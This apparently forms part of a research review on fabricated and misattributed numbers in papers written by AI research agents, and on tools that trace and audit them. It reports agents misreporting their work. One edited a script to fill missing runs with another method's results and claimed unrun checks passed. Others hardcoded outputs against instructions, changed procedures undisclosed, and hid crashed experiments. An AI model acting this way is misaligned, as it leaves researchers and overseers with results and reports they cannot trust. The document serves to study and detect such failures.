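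The language model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, received the labelling guide, the text around the number and the same three entries that the annotators saw. It recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. It accepted none of the six that the annotators couldn't find. A model reviewer may therefore detect a missing result much more reliably than a real result under the wrong label, though six numbers are too few to be sure.

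The two methods work well together. Of the numbers held out from tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of them were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify the numbers it can and using the model to sort the rest for people to review.

### What a list of values has to record

Comparing a draft with a list of permitted values can miss errors like these. Even a list that separates values by condition, like AutoResearchClaw's, can let a single seed's score pass as a mean. To rule out the errors in the table of patterns, the list must record at least each value's method, dataset, experimental condition, metric, statistic and run. The draft must also state these details clearly enough for a program to compare them.

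*NumTrace* (2026), which audits reports by AI agents that work as financial analysts, records these two sides separately. For every number, it records the exact passage the number came from, what the number stands for in that passage, and what the report presents it as, including the company, financial measure, period and unit. If an agent copies last year's revenue correctly and presents it as this year's, the values match but the periods don't.

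For the paper with the fidelity of 0.9992, such a record would have "proposed method" on one side and "baseline" on the other. The comparison wouldn't depend on how many other words the two labels share. But *NumTrace* scores reports against reference answers, which don't exist for a new experiment, so an AI scientist pipeline would have to attach the identity when the experiment code saves the result.

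Agents can record this information. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook that both people and language-model agents use. In one study, a single entry held two files of fitted X-ray data, and the title of one contained a different specimen's code. In two studies that agents recorded, they wrote down the source file, job and accepted fit for every number they reported, but in ordinary text, which a program can't check as reliably as separate fields. The paper recommends binding each stored number to its source file and to the selection or formula that produced it.

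### The gap between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on all 135 submissions. It produced usable results for 99, which contain 14,577 numbers. Most of the others were too large to check with the time or storage available.

| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers per paper | Average share certified | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 4 | 28 | 76% | 11 |
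| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 104 | 63% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 130 | 17% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 159 | 17% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 14% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 12% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 140 | 9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 8% | 0 |

The checker certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from OpenAI's two agents, but only 8 to 17% from the other seven. The figure for GPT-6-Astra comes from four papers with a total of 113 numbers. Paper length may explain some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.6-Sol reports as many numbers per paper as Claude Opus 4.8.

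Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, not how easily the checker can read each agent's files. Their evidence is that the checker certified 50% of GPT-5.6-Sol's traceable numbers in the labelled sample and 49% of the other agents'. But they had built that sample so that the checker had certified about 40% of the numbers taken from each paper, which partly explains why the two percentages are similar.

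If the checker recognised only a third of the traceable numbers in every agent's papers, it could certify not much more than a third of any agent's numbers, even if all of them were traceable. It certified 63% and 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's agents, so it must recognise their traceable numbers much more easily than the other agents'. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from clearer labels in the result files or from sentences that name one result at a time.

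That would still be a useful difference, because clear labels help people and programs trace a number. But it doesn't mean that 92% of the numbers from Claude Fable 5 are false. With Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the checker certified only 14% of the numbers, though 99% of the model's numbers appeared somewhere in its files and the judge rated its papers highly. When the researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers, they found some that were traceable but stood in crowded sentences, and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

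### Whether macros explain the gap

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's agents inserted numbers by macro while the others typed them. The certified shares can't show whether this is true, because the checker replaces each macro with its value before it starts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report separate results for typed and inserted numbers, or how many of each agent's papers used macros.

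The explanation looks doubtful, because the session records in *Into the Unknown* show that two of the agents with low certified shares used macros extensively. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the paper described earlier that has 355 macros, and Claude Opus 5 generated 582 for a paper on quantum simulation. For a paper on colour perception, Opus 5 compared dozens of its macros with the logs and found that they all matched. No paper by either agent passed the integrity check.

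One of Claude Opus 4.8's papers shows how a macro can print a number from the wrong run. The task was to adapt a quantum simulation to the limited connections on a real chip, and the agent had to run its method on four test problems, on each of two chip layouts. On the first layout, it skipped the two problems that needed the most compute. It reasoned that its method would behave exactly like a simpler method it had already run, as it had on the other two problems. It then edited the script that generates the paper's numbers to use the simpler method's entry wherever its own method's run was missing.

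The script filled in the new method's results from another method's run, so a reader who traced the numbers back would find an experiment with a different name. The numbers may well be right, and the agent recorded the substitution in its log of attempts. The agent's final check then looked for runs on only the second layout, but the agent reported that both layouts had passed.

Macros also don't cover every number in the prose. While revising its quantum simulation paper, Claude Opus 5 found an outdated statement about "one of the three" test problems. Its search for typed numbers had missed the statement because it looked only for digits. Claude Opus 4.8 reported that every check on its 355 macros had passed, but later found that a method with 27 features in the text had only 17 in a table.

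Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that using a script to insert values from result files would remove most of the misattribution they observed. They didn't test this, and the session records suggest that the effect would depend on how the script chooses its values. A script can prevent a writer from confusing two similar scores while typing. To prevent the substitution in Claude Opus 4.8's paper, the script would also have to stop with an error when the named run doesn't exist.

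## FabScore: how many fabrications begin before the writing stage

A program that inserts numbers from result files also inserts any false numbers those files contain. The benefit of a better writing stage therefore depends on how often the fault lies earlier, in the data or the experiment code. The best available estimate comes from *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which checked 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers against the papers' code and judged 1,479 of them fabricated, under a very broad definition. Only 206 of these verdicts, about 14%, placed the fault in the reported value itself.

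### How FabScore reaches a verdict

FabScore gives a coding agent a paper and its code. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in four steps:

1. **Result extraction.** It lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, and counts each figure as one claim. It skips settings such as the number of seeds.
2. **Static analysis.** It reads the code, logs and result files without running anything. This settles some claims, for instance when the paper names one model and the code uses another.
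3. **Code execution.** It runs the relevant code for claims that are still open.
4. **Verdict generation.** It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

One verdict is "verified", and three are kinds of fabrication. In a data fabrication, the code uses different data from the paper's. In an experiment fabrication, the code follows a different procedure from the paper's. In a result fabrication, the data and procedure match the paper, but the reported value differs from the one the code produces. The other two verdicts, "no code files" and "insufficient evidence", mean that the agent could not verify the claim.

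A fabrication here is any mismatch between paper, code and results, so an ordinary programming bug counts as well as an invented score. But the agent is told not to call a result fabricated when its code is missing. An ablation that a writer invented, as in Jr. AI Scientist, would usually have no code, so it would count as unverifiable.

Six people with AI research experience examined the 144 fabrications that FabScore detected in a sample of 30 papers with Claude Code as its coding agent. They confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%, but did not look for fabrications it had missed. With OpenAI's Codex as the coding agent, FabScore detected 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270. This suggests that Claude Code missed at least 128, unless Codex divided the results into many more claims.

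### Where the 1,479 fabrications arose

| Verdict | Claims | Share of all claims | Share of fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | About 3,490 | 50.0% | |
| Unverifiable | About 2,010 | 28.8% | |
| Data fabrication | 99 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Experiment fabrication | 1,174 | 16.8% | 79% |
| Result fabrication | 206 | 3.0% | 14% |

Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% (about 177) contradicted a stored log or result file. A program that inserts saved values into the paper should prevent this kind of error. But FabScore also includes real scores from the wrong run in this group, and the program prevents those only if it links each number to the right run.

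The agent found another 10.2% of result fabrications only by rerunning the code, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible values, such as a probability above 1.

If insertion had prevented all 177 conflicts with stored files, the share of fabricated claims would have fallen from 21.2% to 18.7%. That reduction is worthwhile, especially since insertion takes little effort, but most of the fabricated claims would remain.

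### Why 14% is only a rough guide

When a claim has several faults, FabScore counts only the earliest, in the order data, experiment, result. Suppose an experiment uses the wrong formula and logs a score of 71.2, and the writer reports 77.2. FabScore records an experiment fabrication but not the writer's mistake. The count of 206 therefore leaves out an unknown number of writing errors.

Some experiment fabrications may also begin in the writing stage. A mismatch between a paper and its code doesn't show which one is wrong. The code may do something sensible that the writer describes falsely, as happened with the STAR algorithm in AutoResearchClaw's paper on transaction scheduling. The abstract of *FabScore* in the 2026 listing of the machine learning conference ICML instead interprets these fabrications as a sign that AI systems struggle to implement the experiments they describe.

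Giving the writer better information might correct a false description, but inserting numbers would not. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a longer research overview reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's average hallucination score over 12 papers from 9.8 to 2.3. For the older Sonnet 4, the score fell from 8.8 to 5.8.

Mistakes in the verdicts push the estimate the other way. The human reviewers disagreed with 25 of Claude Code's 144 verdicts, and in 18 of those, Claude Code had labeled an experiment fabrication as a result fabrication. If it made this mistake equally often in the full set, about 185 of the 206 result fabrications would belong in the experiment category. That figure is probably too high, because one misunderstood program can produce many wrong verdicts in a single paper. A corrected verdict also doesn't rule out a writing error, since the paper may not match the log even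 when the code is also wrong.

Because FabScore counts claims, it gives extra weight to faults in code. One faulty metric can make a whole table wrong, and FabScore then counts every number in it, whereas a copying error usually affects one number. The writing stage could therefore account for well over 14% of distinct mistakes.

The choice of papers also affects the percentages. About half of the fabricated claims come from 27 papers that Agents4Science rejected. Without those papers, result fabrications would make up about 20% of the total. The data support the conclusion that most of the fabricated claims FabScore found involve a fault in the data or the procedure, but not a precise percentage for pipelines in general.

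### What insertion would pass on unchanged

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the reason for each fabrication. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of claims.

| Reason | Claims | Effect of inserting numbers by program |
|---|---|---|
| Mock data replace the real data | 64 | Prints the result from the mock data |
| The dataset is wrong or does not exist | 21 | None |
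| Figures about the data contradict the data files | 14 | Could correct some of them |
| Simulated or hardcoded values replace part of the experiment | 524 | Prints those values |
| A formula or metric is wrong | 282 | Prints the wrong score |
| The code's logic differs from the description | 221 | Leaves the mismatch in place |
| Other experiment faults | 147 | Mostly none |
| The paper contradicts stored logs or files | 177 | Prevents most of them |
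| The paper contradicts a new run | 21 | Prints the stored value, if there is one |
| Impossible values and others | 8 | Depends on where the value came from |

The largest group includes a submission to Agents4Science that reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA. The paper defines this rate as the share of episodes that reach the task's goal within a limited number of steps. But the evaluation script adds random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting successful episodes.

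If the script saved its output, a macro would copy the 85.5 correctly, a registry would contain it and an evidence tag could point to it. The ± 4.5 would look like variation between real experiments, although it only reflects noise the script added. The best time to catch this is before the experiment runs, when AutoResearchClaw inspects the experiment's code for hardcoded metrics.

Reviewers who see only the paper have little chance of noticing a fabricated experiment. On the Agents4Science papers, AI reviewers criticised 32.5% of the claims that FabScore classified as result fabrications, but only 10.2% of those it classified as experiment fabrications. Most of the successful criticisms pointed to contradictions within the paper, and a consistently simulated experiment may not contain any.

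Fabrication of this kind also occurs when agents aren't writing a paper. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers by writing the code from scratch and saving their results as data files. In several tasks, an agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow calculations, and then filled the files with approximations, fixed values or fitted curves.

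One of these tasks used DMRG, a numerical method for systems of many interacting quantum particles. The method improves its solution by sweeping repeatedly across the system, but the sweeping stage in the agent's program only repeated the initial warm-up. The figure scripts then took their values from exponential decay formulas instead of the simulation. The agent had fitted these formulas in advance and typed the decay constants into the code. The values in several important figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

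The instructions had explicitly forbidden hardcoded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually forget such rules during long tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also don't report how many runs contained fabricated data. The best agent they tested used GPT-5.3-Codex, so the case is better evidence of how this failure happens than of how often it happens with late-2026 models.

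The pipeline has to establish that the simulation produced the data file that the figure script loads. Loading saved data would not have been enough by itself, because the agent could have saved the output of its formulas first.

### Real measurements from the wrong experiment

Experiment code can also produce real measurements that don't test the paper's claim. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 runs in which an agent tried to reproduce well-known machine learning papers. They found problems in 17 runs, often several in the same run, and sorted the problems into five patterns.

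| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops before completing the study | 16 | For an image generator called DDIM, it never ran the slower method that DDIM is supposed to beat |
| It changes the procedure without disclosing this | 6 | It trained the summarisation model PEGASUS from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version |
| It omits or replaces an essential part | 5 | It tested the language model BERT on different tasks from those in the original paper |
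| A small experiment reverses the original conclusion | 4 | An image model called ViT lost to older designs because it had no large-scale pretraining |
| It saves results under an unexpected name | 2 | A file used "acc" where the checking program expected "accuracy" |

In the PEGASUS run, the agent trained the model for three rounds on 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART. If a program copied these scores into a paper, every number would match the file it came from. But the scores measure how quickly an untrained network learns, whereas the original study measured the benefit of pretraining.

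A better writer could make such a paper accurate by describing the smaller experiment and withdrawing the comparison with the original. Changing the description would also remove the mismatch in many of FabScore's experiment fabrications. The writing stage is therefore more useful than one would expect from the 14% figure, as long as the writer receives the code and configuration along with the scores. The paper might then have very little to report, which is the right outcome when the experiment didn't work.

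In another case, the agent was testing PPO, a method for training software through trial and error, on tasks that require continuous control of simulated bodies. All nine runs on these tasks crashed. The writer left this failure out of the report and claimed success at continuous control based on CartPole, a simpler task with only a few possible actions.

If a program looks for "accuracy" and finds only the unexpected name "acc", it has no number to insert. Unless the build stops there, this naming error in the experiment code can lead to an invented number in the paper.

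The study's counts are approximate. The main text says that the agent replaced the text generator in one experiment with a lookup of exact strings, but the appendix describes a different failure in that experiment. The main text also cites DPR, a retrieval method, as an example of misnamed output, but the appendix lists it among the 13 runs without problems. Modest hardware may partly explain the high number of incomplete runs, since the printed specification for the DPR run calls for a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory.

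### FARS: a low fabrication rate without a clear cause

Two of FabScore's sources, version 1 of The AI Scientist and FARS, have writing stages that can be compared. In the first, a model typed the results from its own notes. The company Analemma used FARS in 2026 to produce 166 papers in 417 hours. Chen and colleagues checked 30 papers from each system.

| | The AI Scientist | FARS |
|---|---|---|
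| Claims | 1,271 | 1,352 |
| Verified | 82.5% | 97.9% |
| Unverifiable | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Data fabrication | 0% | 0% |
| Experiment fabrication | 8.5% | 0% |
| Result fabrication | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| Papers with a fabrication | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Result fabrications make up 39% of The AI Scientist's fabrications, a far larger share than in the full set. Chen and colleagues suggest that the system's fixed datasets and code templates prevented data fabrications. If so, the writing stage matters more in a pipeline whose experiments are tightly controlled.

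FARS has a much more careful writing stage (Tang, Sun and colleagues, *FARS*, 2026). The experiment stage saves its results in a set location so that the writing stage can refer to them programmatically. An Analysis Agent then examines the proposal, plan and results, and writes a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments and files behind it. The agent makes the plots by running scripts on the saved results.

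A separate Writing Agent drafts the paper from this blueprint, section by section. The system then checks the draft's numbers against the source files and looks for unsupported or overstated claims. ScientistOne also settles its claims before writing the prose. Tang and colleagues don't specify whether a program inserts the numbers or the model types them.

They believe that this design reduces hallucinated results, but they didn't test FARS without the blueprint or the numerical check. The comparison with The AI Scientist can't isolate the design's effect, because the two systems also differ in their models, research topics and how they run experiments.

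FARS had no experiment fabrications in the FabScore sample. A check of the draft's numbers can't explain that, but features of the experiment stage might. Before each experiment, a second agent compares the plan with the proposal. The system also provides preinstalled software, stored copies of common models and datasets, and a cluster of 160 graphics processors, so agents have fewer failed downloads and crashes to work around. FARS accepts negative results as papers, which may also make agents less likely to fake a success. Nobody has tested these features separately either.

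The rate of 0.4% may also be too low. Volunteer reviewers, who had access to the code, logs and raw outputs, reported integrity problems in 39 of 140 FARS papers (28%). FabScore found fabrications in 10% of its smaller sample. The two figures measure different things, because the reviewers also looked for false citations and badly designed experiments. But 21 of their 282 reviews described fabricated or unverifiable results, and 37 described inconsistencies such as numbers that differed between the abstract and a table.

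FabScore's example of a result fabrication is a FARS paper that reports a difference of about 10 percentage points in a detection rate, when the correct value, in the saved results file, is 2.2. FARS's numerical check either missed the discrepancy or did not lead to a correction.
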